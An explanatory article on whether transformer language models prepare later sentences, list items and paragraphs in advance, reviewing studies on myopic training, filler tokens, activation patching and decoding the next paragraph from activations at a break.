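# Do language models work on several parts of a text at once? Parallel processing at sentence, line and paragraph breaks

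## How a transformer works through a text, and what the claim of parallel processing says

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It takes in text as tokens (words, parts of words, or marks such as a comma or a line break) and writes by adding one token at a time to the end. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, nearly all of which use the same architecture, the transformer.

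A language model outputs one token at a time, but this is weak evidence that it computes only one token ahead. To produce a single token, a large model passes its input through dozens of layers, and nothing in the design prevents the results from being used for later tokens too. Training may even encourage this, since according to *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), it adjusts a model's weights to improve predictions at later tokens as well as at the current one.

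The question is whether a model starts work on the next item in a text before it finishes the current one. An item can be a sentence, a line of verse, a list entry or a paragraph. A semantic transition is the point where a text moves from one item, topic or goal to another. A boundary token is the full stop, comma, line break or paragraph break that marks the end of a unit. Any early work on the next item must happen at some token and in some layer, and the architecture limits where that can be.

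### Tokens, positions and layers

A token's place in the sequence is its position. At each position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of several hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, and that result stays in the vector unless a later layer removes it. Before the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using these probabilities. The model's internal vectors are called its activations. They change with the text, while the weights are fixed after training.

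A layer has two parts. The first, attention, fetches information from other positions. It forms a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each position within reach, and takes in a mix of the values stored there, weighted by how well the keys match. Keys and values are simple linear projections of the residual stream at their own positions. The second part, a small network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at one position without consulting any other. Adapting the notation of DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write x(i, l) for the residual stream at position i as it enters layer l. One layer then does this:

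y(i, l) = x(i, l) + Attention( x(1, l), …, x(i, l) )

x(i, l+1) = y(i, l) + MLP( y(i, l) )

The attention term stops at i because a causal mask gives every later position a weight of zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training has to hide later tokens because they do not exist yet when a model generates text.

The mask also means that the activations at position i never change once the model has computed them, because they don't depend on anything after i. The software can therefore keep the keys and values of all earlier positions in memory, called the KV cache, and reuse them for each new token. In models whose attention runs in both directions, however, one new token changes the keys and values at every position, as *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) points out.

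A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next-token prediction. All of a prompt's tokens are available from the start, so a single pass processes every position at once, layer by layer. *Stream2LLM* (2026) calls this the prefill phase and contrasts it with decoding, where the token at position 11 does not exist until the pass at position 10 has finished. Generating text therefore takes one pass per token, and each pass computes only the newest position and takes the rest from the cache.

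Some systems write several pieces of text at once. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, fine-tuned models to read and write several streams of text in every pass. Jin, Cheng and colleagues, in *Learning to Keep a Promise*, trained a model to tag independent stretches of its answer so that separate threads could write them in parallel. These are engineering changes, so they are not evidence about what an ordinary model does at the end of a sentence.

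### What a later position can read

In the equations, attention in layer 21 works on the vectors that enter layer 21. So whatever layer 20 writes at position 10 is available to layer 21 and above, at position 10 and at every later position. Layers 1 to 20 at those later positions cannot use it, even though it is already in memory. Positions 9 and earlier cannot use it at any layer.

This looks wasteful. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020, hereafter *Feedback Memory*) objected early on that the model cannot start from the most developed representations of the past, even though they already exist. The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers* why designers accept this. If layer 1 at position 11 could read layer 40 at position 10, it would have to wait for position 10 to finish, and training could no longer process a whole text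 in parallel. The speed of parallel training is a large part of why transformers were worth building.

The top layer differs from the others because no attention uses its output. That output can affect later positions only through the choice of a token, which enters the bottom layer at the next position. Reasoning models use this route from the top of the stack back to the bottom whenever they write out intermediate steps.

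Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, illustrate the problem with a story about a man who takes his fishing pole to "the bank". Suppose the model identifies this as a river bank only in its sixth layer. At every later token, layers 1 to 5 still treat the word as ambiguous, so the model can wrongly answer yes when asked whether the bank has a cash machine.

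### A two-item list in a 40-layer model

Suppose a model with 40 layers, as many as Meta's LLaMA 2 13B, is given the prompt "Pack one fruit and one tool:" and answers "a pear, a hammer". If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the prompt fills positions 1 to 7 and the answer fills positions 8 to 12. The model produces each answer token in the pass at the position before it. The pass at "pear" (position 9) produces the comma, the pass at the comma (10) produces the second "a", and the pass at that "a" (11) produces "hammer".

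Now suppose that the model starts on the second item early. At "pear", where the immediate task is only to predict a comma, some of the middle layers work on the second half of the request, and layer 18 computes something like "common hand tool". The pass at the comma can use this from layer 19 onwards, and by layer 26 it has narrowed this to "hammer". At position 11, attention in layer 27 reads that result from the comma, and the remaining layers turn it into a prediction.

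Here, "working on the next item" is a relay in which each pass leaves partial results in the cache and later passes read them. No process runs between passes. Every hand-over moves the information up at least one layer, so a relay can have at most 40 legs, and only a few if it starts in a late layer. If "hammer" had first appeared at "pear" in layer 38, later positions could have used it only in layers 39 and 40. That might have been enough to raise the word's score, but hardly enough to work anything out from it.

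The example also shows how evidence for parallel processing can mislead. The token right after the comma, "a", already belongs to the second item, so some preparation for the next item at a boundary token is ordinary next-token prediction, which nobody disputes. Only signs of "hammer", two tokens after the comma, would be evidence of anything more.

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether trained models relay information like this when it is already in the text. They gave five models a prompt containing a secret code followed by filler, and kept only the newest 512 positions in the cache, so the code's own keys and values were gone when the model had to name it. Any remaining information about the code had to be in the stored activations of later tokens. At the shortest distance where this held, with four candidate codes (guessing would score 25%), Mistral 7B was right 97% of the time, Muse Glimmer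 30B 100%, Llama 3.1 8B 82% and Qwen2.5 0.5B 32%. The two best models both have layers that can attend only a limited distance back, so they may have learned in training to pass information along. A plan would have to be passed along in the same way, and how well this works evidently depends on the model.

The layer limit also shows up in real failures. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. Among the queries that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, they could read the intermediate person at the end of the inner phrase in 49% of cases, first at layer 7.7 on average. They could read the final answer at the last token in 71% of cases, first at layer 16.9 on average. They then took queries that models got wrong despite having learned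 both facts, copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position, and let the rest of the pass run. This corrected up to 66% of the failures. That figure is an upper bound, since it counts a query as corrected if any pair of layers worked, but it is hard to explain unless the right information was often present and had appeared in too late a layer.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied the same limit by inserting the intermediate entity at one chosen layer. In two Qwen models, insertion in the early to middle layers raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6% to 20–26%, but insertion in late layers did not help. So when the model still has to build on a plan for the next item, the plan's usefulness depends on the layer in which it forms.

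### Three readings of the claim, and a rival

"The model works on several parts at once" can mean different things. On one reading, which we can call shared activations, the vector at a single position serves two goals. At "pear" it would hold information that predicts the comma and also something about hammers. The vector has room for both. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream often has subspaces set aside for tokens other than the current one, and a single attention head commonly works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. But many neurons also share this space. By their count, the layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer model contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

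*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5. Researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, and it wrote the numbers. As it did so, a readout of the words that its activations tended to produce, then or later, ranked "thoughts" and "consciousness" near the top until the last few layers, where the next number took over. The model was working on two goals at the same point in the text, but this does not amount to early work on a next item, because the introspection was never part of the text that followed.

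In a second reading, every position on the way to the transition does a little of the work, as "pear" and the comma did in the relay above, and no single position ever holds the whole plan. In the remaining reading, the model does most of the work at boundary tokens. This is somewhat intuitive because a comma or a paragraph break has little meaning of its own to process, and the text after it depends heavily on what the next item is. If this reading is right, boundary tokens should be good places to look for planning sites, the positions and layers where a representation of a later word is stored and used.

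These readings can be true together, and one experiment hints at a mixture. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B write 60 guesses at the heights of random adults, separated by commas, and fitted regressions from the activations to later numbers in the list. At the commas, the regressions could predict upcoming numbers from the early layers onward. At the numbers themselves, the early and middle layers reflected the current number, and only the later layers carried information about upcoming ones. In both cases, the signal was much weaker for numbers further ahead.

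One would expect this if boundary tokens did more of the work on later text and other tokens did some of it after finishing their own processing. But the models wrote without any randomness, so the list so far determines the rest. Activations that summarise the earlier part well will therefore predict the later part to some degree, even if the model has planned nothing.

The main rival explanation needs no plan. When the model reaches position 11 and has to name a tool, attention goes back to the word "tool" in the prompt, and the model chooses the name in that one pass. This takes little compute because the cache keeps every earlier position available. Mozer and colleagues regard it as typical of transformers that they often put off selecting the relevant information until a prediction needs it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) found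 that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, improvises on a rhyming task where earlier work had found Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a word in advance. On programming problems, Gemma switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

The look-back account is hard to pin down. The colon at position 7 comes after the entire request, so the model could have chosen both the pear and the hammer there, before writing a word. At position 11 it would still look back at the prompt, but it would find a choice already made. In the strict version of the look-back account, it finds only the request. Information that appears at "pear" or at the comma is similarly ambiguous. The model may have computed it there for later use (pre-caching), or it may have needed it for the next token anyway, with the information remaining available afterwards (breadcrumbs). The output is the same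 in all these cases, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computations.

### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information out of a model's activations. To look for early work on the second item, a researcher could collect the activations at the comma from thousands of packing lists, label each with the tool that came later, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Success would show that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, so *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same probe on arbitrary labels and counting only the difference between the two scores. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which covers 12 tasks, researchers would have wrongly classed the colours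 of objects as readable in all six models tested if they had skipped this check. Failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because a linear probe, the usual kind, can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses.

Activation patching goes further and tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a simple procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by the corresponding saved one. The researcher checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, then repeats the test for other layers and positions.

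For the packing list, the second prompt could ask for a toy instead of a tool. If patching the comma's activations from the toy run into the tool run makes the model write "ball", then the activations at the comma influenced its choice. If the model instead attends back to the word "tool", which is still in the prompt, it should still write "hammer". That result wouldn't prove that the model looks back, though, because Heimersheim and Nanda warn that models contain backup components which take over when a patch disables the usual ones. They cite a case where these compensated for about 70% of the loss. They also distinguish between two directions of patching. Copying activations from an intact run into a spoiled one shows which are enough to restore a behaviour, while copying from a spoiled run into an intact one shows which the behaviour needs. The results often differ.

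In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the model's activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common version, in which the vector v is the average activation in one set of cases minus the average in a contrasting set, for example commas before a hammer and commas before a saw. The model then runs with h + αv in place of the activation h, where α sets the strength of the push. A consistent change in the output is evidence that the direction has causal influence. Barez and colleagues add that the push may disturb several features at once, or may work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes cases where a vector shifts the output although the standard readout finds nothing. If a push at the comma turns the hammer into a saw two tokens later, the comma can carry a choice of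 tool. To find out whether the model puts one there without steering, a researcher also needs the probe and the patch.

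## How much of the work at one token serves later tokens

If a model works on the hammer while it is still at "pear", it must have learned to do this in training, since nobody programs it in. The mathematics of training shows how this could happen. It also suggests an experiment in which researchers change the training so that the model cannot learn to work ahead, then measure how much worse it performs.

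### How a later error changes earlier work

In training, the model reads a text of n tokens and at every position i gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position, ℓ(i), is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is small when the model expected the right token. Training lowers the sum of the losses:

ℓ = ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(n)

To do this, the software computes how fast ℓ changes with each weight (the gradient) and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces ℓ.

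The model uses the same weights θ at every position. Wu, Morris and Levine, in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, take the gradient apart by pretending that each position has its own copy of the weights, θ(1) to θ(n). Because of the causal mask, the loss at position j depends only on copies 1 to j. The gradient is then a sum over pairs of positions:

gradient of ℓ = sum over all i ≤ j of ∂ℓ(j) / ∂θ(i)

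These terms form a square table, with a row for each position i where the model computes something and a column for each position j where it makes an error. The diagonal terms, where i = j, improve the prediction of the next token. The off-diagonal terms, where i < j, carry an error at a later token back to the computation at an earlier one. If the training text contains "a pear, a hammer" and the model gives "hammer" a low probability at position 11, the term for i = 9 and j = 11 measures whether a different computation at "pear", position 9, would have helped.

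The terms can conflict. The diagonal term at "pear" pushes the weights towards whatever best predicts the comma, while an off-diagonal term may push the same weights towards something that helps only with "hammer". The update follows the sum of the terms, so training can make a model prepare for later text even if this makes its prediction at the current token somewhat worse, provided that the later gain is large enough.

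Wu and colleagues measured the two parts of the gradient at successive training checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The diagonal part was consistently larger, even though there are far more off-diagonal terms. Next-token prediction dominates training, at least in a model of this size.

### Training with the later errors cut off

Pre-caching and breadcrumbs both leave useful information at "pear", so finding it there with a probe doesn't show which one produced it. Only pre-caching needs the off-diagonal terms, because nothing else in training favours a computation that is useless for the next token. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models without these terms, a method they call myopic training.

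The forward pass runs as usual, and attention at position 11 reads the vectors at "pear" and the comma. But when the software works backwards from the loss at position 11 to find which computations to adjust, it treats the vectors from earlier positions as constants. The error still adjusts the computation at position 11, including the key and value matrices through which this position reads the earlier vectors, but not the computation that produced those vectors. A myopic model can therefore learn to use whatever earlier positions contain, but training doesn't reward it for putting anything there for later use.

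The myopia gap is the loss of the myopic model minus the loss of an ordinary one. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be close to zero. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to a properly myopic model under certain conditions. One of these is that the loss is strongly convex, which is not true of real neural networks, so the evidence for language models comes from the experiments.

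They started with an artificial task in which pre-caching is plainly useful. At each step n the model receives a random number x(n) and a switch z(n), which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

y(n) = x(n) if the switch is 0

y(n) = sin(10·x(n−1)) + … + sin(10·x(n−10)) if the switch is 1

The current answer never includes the sine of the current number. A network with only two layers can compute one sine at each position and add up ten of them later, but it has great trouble computing all ten at once when the switch comes on.

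With p = 0.3, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03. Always answering zero would give 1.26. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary model after its first layer. With p = 0.01, the model has no use for about 90% of the sines (0.99 to the tenth power is 0.90), yet the ordinary model still reached a loss of 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model. A transformer can evidently learn to compute something in advance that it will probably not use.

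Wu and colleagues found a similar result with multiplication. They trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit one, the ordinary network got 99% right and the myopic one 26%.

On natural language, the difference nearly disappeared. The same architecture, with 124 million parameters and trained on 4.6 million short passages of web text, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context without learning to prepare information for later tokens, which strongly supports the breadcrumbs explanation at this scale. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there is little context and it can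 use all its computation to predict the next token, but it fell behind later in the text.

A small gap could mislead, though, because a model might sacrifice a lot at each token and recover nearly all of it later. To check this, Wu and colleagues froze the ordinary model and trained a second network that read the frozen model's past activations but only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which means the ordinary GPT-2 was giving up only about 0.02 per token to help with later ones.

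The researchers then repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters up, and they judge that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion.

The direction of this trend is more reliable than its slope. The researchers fine-tuned each Pythia model after ordinary training instead of training it from scratch. Old pre-caching may survive fine-tuning for a while, so the gap partly reflects how much of it the new training had time to undo. The largest model was also trained in batches of 64 passages and the smallest in batches of 512, so the largest received eight times as many updates, though at a lower learning rate. Pre-caching could be substantial in today's largest open-weight models, which reach a trillion parameters, but results that stop at 2.8 billion aren't enough to estimate how much they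 do.

### How far ahead the activations carry information

Myopic training requires a second model. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) instead took already trained models and measured how closely the activations on a prompt are related to the activations several tokens into the answer.

Raw activations are too large for this. A single short prompt in one of their tasks produces about 590,000 numbers. The researchers therefore trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow gap and tries to rebuild it on the other side. The gap here was a single label out of 256, so prompts with broadly similar activations received the same label. A second autoencoder gave one of 64 labels to the final-layer vector behind each token of the answer. The researchers then counted how often each pair of labels occurred together and computed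 the mutual information:

I(A; B) = sum over all a, b of p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) · p(b) ) ]

A is the label for the prompt and B is the label for a later vector. Their mutual information is zero if the labels are independent, and it grows the more one label narrows down the other. Dividing it by the highest value in the same experiment gives the normalised mutual information, which shows how the link between the labels changes along an answer but not the absolute amount of planning. The method has a clear advantage over a probe because it doesn't train a classifier to predict the later token, and such a classifier could succeed by learning the task itself.

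The models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-3. In one task they continued sequences from an invented grammar in which nearby symbols strongly constrain each other. The normalised mutual information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. A model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same decay.

In the other task, the prompt listed the edges of a small graph in random order, and the model had to write a path from a start node to a goal. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the model's activations on the prompt shared more information with the choice of the second than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might. With four intermediate nodes, the shared information stayed comparatively high along the whole path. How far ahead the model plans thus seems to depend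 on the task.

Two features of the set-up weaken this conclusion. First, the prompt label summarises activations from every position and nearly every layer, including low layers that mostly encode the edges. The edges largely determine the answer, so there would be some shared information even if the model worked out each node only on reaching it. Second, every token counted towards the training loss on the grammar, but only the answer did on the graphs. At nearly every position in the graph prompts, preparation therefore had no next-token prediction to compete with, and only the off-diagonal terms applied. Ordinary text is more like the grammar in this respect.

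The researchers also compared next-token training with multi-token training, in which extra output heads predict tokens further ahead. Both kinds of model write one token at a time. If next-token training kept models from preparing far ahead, the extra heads should make them prepare much further ahead. On the grammar, the extra heads slowed the decay only slightly. On the long paths, they raised accuracy from 60% to 85% and spread the information a little more evenly, but on the short paths they lowered accuracy from 92% to 88%. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues find no consistent difference between the two training methods, which is what one would expect if the off-diagonal terms already encourage preparation where it helps.

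Each graph contained two correct paths and at least one decoy of equal length that never reached the goal. When the model solved a graph, the researchers checked whether the prompt's activations also held information about the correct path that the model did not write. In ordinary models, the activations held 7.6 times as much information about this path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The activations therefore carry information about two continuations at once, but this doesn't show that the model weighs them against each other. A simpler explanation is that the model works backwards from the goal and comes across both paths, because the goal node has exactly two neighbours, one on each correct path.

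On real text, the model seemed to do less work for later tokens. In an eight-layer model trained on web pages, the choice of the next token shared most information with the latest 16 positions, and most of that came from the last one. Earlier positions still contributed.

### Computation on meaningless tokens

Rows of dots make it easier to isolate pre-caching because the token after a dot is another dot, which takes hardly any work to predict. If a model computes something there that depends on the question and helps with the answer, the breadcrumbs hypothesis cannot explain it.

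Wu and colleagues used zeros for this purpose in their multiplication task, padding numbers of up to five digits to a length of ten. With the padding, the ordinary network improved to 99% accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers, while the myopic network fell from 39% to 5%. The myopic network's training did not reward it for computing anything useful at the zeros, and the extra length probably made the real digits harder to find.

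Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, had shown in more detail how such filler can help. They trained a transformer with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero, digit by digit and ignoring carries. It reached 100% accuracy with dots between the list and the answer, but without them it failed on the harder lists, even after five times as many training steps. The model can add a different pair of entries at each dot and check in the next layer whether a third entry completes the pair. At the answer position, it then only needs to check whether there was a match at any dot.

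Filler dots add positions but no layers, so they help with work that splits into independent parts, and much less with a long chain in which every step needs the previous result. Teaching the network to use the dots was also hard, because it learned only from examples that spelled out the parallel steps. Pfau and colleagues note that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks.

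Many later models do improve with filler tokens, without special training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that small open models gained up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, though long runs of the padding token made most of the models much worse. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 large models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication but none on nested arithmetic. GLM-5 and two Qwen models showed no significant gain on either task, and GPT-5.5 solved nearly every problem without filler.

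Filler can raise a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't use it to work on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens in one Qwen model from attending to anything before them, filler still improved accuracy on multiplication without worked examples. The filler tokens had no access to the numbers being multiplied, so the improvement could not have come from computing with those numbers at the filler tokens. Filler also shifts the positions of later tokens and redistributes attention, and either effect might be enough to change the result.

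To rule this out, researchers have to look at the contents of the filler positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) does this for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, open models with 671 billion and one trillion parameters. On small systems of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% in DeepSeek and from 18% to 36% in Kimi. Filler placed before the question didn't raise accuracy, as one would expect if the models use filler to work on the question.

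In another of their tasks, the model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. To see where the parts of such a sum appear, they used the logit lens, which passes a vector from a middle layer through the model's final output matrix and lists the tokens that score highest. In DeepSeek, the first number was most readable at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

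They then tested whether the answer depends on this content. They took the cached keys and values at the filler positions from a run on one question (the donor) and put them into a run on another, changing nothing else. For pairs of questions that differed only in the fact to recall, the donor question's answer moved from about 96th place among the model's candidates to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. For questions about the sum of two facts, swapping only the 12 positions where the first number was readable moved the donor's answer up 65 places, nearly as far as swapping the whole filler region (70 places). Swapping only the other 41 positions moved it up 12 places.

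This is good evidence for a relay in which different positions do different parts of the work, and against a strict look-back account, at least for these prompts. Without filler, up to 15.8% of the attention from DeepSeek's answer position went to the question. With filler, this fell to 3–4% in the same layer, and most of the difference went to the filler dots. The model was using results it had already computed, although the low rate of complete swaps shows it also used other sources.

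The dots did not make the computation deeper. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as they would have in a single pass at the answer position. The effect also occurs when the model writes the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in words but told not to in this test, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with dots and to 46% with counting.

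### What an average hides at a boundary

Pre-caching therefore exists, and in some large models it is causally important. But none of these measurements show whether it is rare or heavily concentrated at the ends of sentences. Wu and colleagues break the loss down by distance from the start of a text, but not by kind of token. Suppose GPT-2's extra loss, which averages 0.02 per token, all fell on one token in twenty, roughly the share of full stops in ordinary prose. The loss at each full stop would then rise by 0.4, enough to cut the probability of the correct next token by a third. An even spread over all tokens would produce the same average. Wu and colleagues also used passages of only 64 tokens, which leave little room for a plan that spans paragraphs.

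The gradient suggests where a model might prepare for later tokens, but it does not clearly point to boundary tokens. When the next token is almost certain, the diagonal term is close to zero and competes little with the off-diagonal terms. This happens at "pear", where a comma nearly has to follow. At a full stop, the first word of the new sentence is often hard to predict, so the diagonal term is large. A model might therefore prepare more on the easy tokens just before a break than at the break itself. But predicting that first word already takes some idea of what the sentence will be about, so information about the next item could show up at the full stop as breadcrumbs.

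The mutual-information study cannot settle this either, because it gives the whole prompt a single label or, on web text, groups positions in blocks of 16. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that their method captures average behaviour, not behaviour on single prompts. Fifty filler dots after a complete question give a model far more room for computation than one comma in a list, and they never require it to finish one item while starting another. To get evidence about boundaries, researchers have to examine activations at the break itself, for instance by decoding the next paragraph from them or by tracing a planned rhyme to the end of a line.

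## Reading the next paragraph from the break before it

If the activations at a paragraph break contain information about the next paragraph, researchers should be able to recover some of it without the rest of the text. In several studies, they have tried to use the activations at one position to reconstruct the words the model was about to write.

### From the word after next to a whole paragraph

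The method began with single words. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) saved the activation of one token at one layer of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. They then ran the model on an unrelated prompt and replaced the last token's activation at the same layer with the saved one. For example, the saved activation might come from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in". The researchers supply the real next token, "New", and check whether the model continues with "York". If it does so more often than "New" alone would explain, the activation held information about the word after next.

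Handwritten prompts worked poorly, so Pal and colleagues trained a prefix of ten artificial tokens for each layer to draw out as much information as possible. The model then got the second token right in about 48% of cases, compared with 20% for a simple table of which token most often follows which. Accuracy on the second token was highest with activations from the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to read in the last layer. The researchers tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so accuracy on text in general is probably lower than 48%.

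In the layer where the method worked best, it was slightly less accurate when the activation came from a punctuation mark (48%) than when it came from a lowercase word (52%). The punctuation figure covers marks of every kind, though, including hyphens.

A model sometimes needs to predict the word after next to choose the next one. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied Future Lens at positions where a model chooses between "a" and "an", and found that the late layers already predict the word that follows the article. English grammar makes the choice of article depend on that word, so this result is not evidence of pre-caching.

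Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to paragraphs in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*. They had Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers, write 1,000 short texts that dealt with one topic and then another. They copied the activations at each text's paragraph break, in every layer, into a prompt that contained only a start marker and a paragraph break, and then let the model write.

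They compared the result with the original second paragraph using an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way and around 1 if the texts are unrelated. The average distance was 0.97 without copied activations and 0.21 with them.

This comparison favors the method, because the copied activations include the last layer, which determines the first word. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore also added the paragraph's first one or two real tokens to the empty prompt. The distance fell to 0.62 with one token and to 0.30 with two. This suggests that the break held somewhat more information about the paragraph than its first two tokens do, though two tokens reveal a lot when a paragraph opens by naming its topic.

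Informal tests on more complicated topics gave mixed results. For "alternative energy storage", the model wrote about alternative energy sources and left out storage. For recent findings in astrophysics, it wrote about artificial intelligence all three times, which matches little more than the word "recent". In one odd case, all three samples opened with a disclaimer, but two then turned to the right topic, renewable energy. In those two, the activations evidently still influenced the topic after the first words.

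### Two decoders for the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, turned this into a general method and applied it to ordinary documents. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write up to a million texts in response to varied prompts. They split the texts at the paragraph breaks and built two decoders, each meant to reproduce a paragraph from only the activations at the break before it.

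As in the 2024 study, the continuation decoder copies the activations into an empty prompt and lets the model write up to 128 tokens. It needs no training, so it can't learn to guess the next paragraph from patterns in a training set.

The autoencoder decoder uses SONAR, a pair of networks that compress a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers and rebuild the passage from it. The researchers trained a linear map on 100,000 examples to predict the next paragraph's SONAR vector from everything that the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers add to the residual stream at the break. SONAR then turns the predicted vector into text.

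The main score was cosine similarity, where higher is better. The continuation decoder reached 0.43 on average and the autoencoder decoder 0.55. The model scored 0.20 when it wrote from an empty prompt and 0.50 when it also received the first five real tokens of the paragraph. It scored 0.82 when it regenerated the paragraph from the whole preceding text, which is the realistic ceiling because the model would not write exactly the same paragraph twice.

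By this measure, the activations at a break carry about as much information about the next paragraph as five of its tokens. But the estimate depends on the embedding model. With a different one, the continuation decoder scored 0.33 and the five-token baseline scored 0.44.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, grade how well the subject and details matched. It rated 76% of the autoencoder decoder's texts as being on a related subject or closer, compared with 43% for the continuation decoder, 51% for the ten-token baseline and 4% for the empty prompt. The continuation decoder did better than the autoencoder decoder on details, reproducing them with some supporting facts in 15% of cases compared with 3%. Rewriting from the full context did so in 79%.

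In one example, the original paragraph advised readers to learn what triggers their migraines. The autoencoder decoder produced a repetitive passage about managing migraine, while the continuation decoder produced a fluent one about sleep. For a paragraph about a poetry conference in Toronto, the continuation decoder produced the right kind of paragraph, a conference report, but with almost none of the original content and with placeholders for the year, date and place.

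These scores do not separate information about the next paragraph from information about the document. The paragraph before the one on migraine triggers is very likely about migraine too, so activations that only summarise the text so far would give the trained decoder much of the information it needs. An empty prompt is too weak a baseline to rule this out. A stricter baseline would give the decoder activations from the middle of the previous paragraph, where the subject is the same but the next paragraph is further away.

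Pochinkov and colleagues also looked for a plan of the whole document. They trained a linear map from the activations at the break after the prompt to an outline of the text that followed. The decoded outline matched the subject of the real one at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal details with it in only 24%. For example, the map decoded an outline on college costs and student loans as a list of school expenditure by grade. A model with three billion parameters may not plan whole documents, or it may store the plan in a form that a linear map can't decode.

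### When the second topic appears

A sudden change of topic gives a cleaner test, because a summary of the first paragraph doesn't help predict the second. Pochinkov and colleagues used 20 pairs of unrelated topics and applied the continuation decoder to every token from ten before the break to ten after it. They switched to Gemma 2 9B because Llama merges a full stop and a following paragraph break into one token, so the two can't be examined separately. According to a longer blog post about the project, also called *ParaScopes*, the prompts asked the model not to name either topic, so that the first word of a paragraph would not reveal its topic.

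For each position, the model wrote 64 continuations, and the researchers compared them with the original paragraphs. The average similarity to the second paragraph across the 20 pairs was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In one example, the first paragraph was about blockchain and the second about ancient Mayan architecture. Before the break, the decoder produced text close to the blockchain paragraph and almost nothing related to architecture. At the break, its text was closer to the architecture paragraph than to the blockchain one.

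A plan isn't needed to explain the score after the break, because by then the model has already written part of the second paragraph. The jump from 0.12 to 0.48 is more interesting. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that Gemma does fairly little planning ahead and typically forms or refines its plan for a paragraph only when it processes the break.

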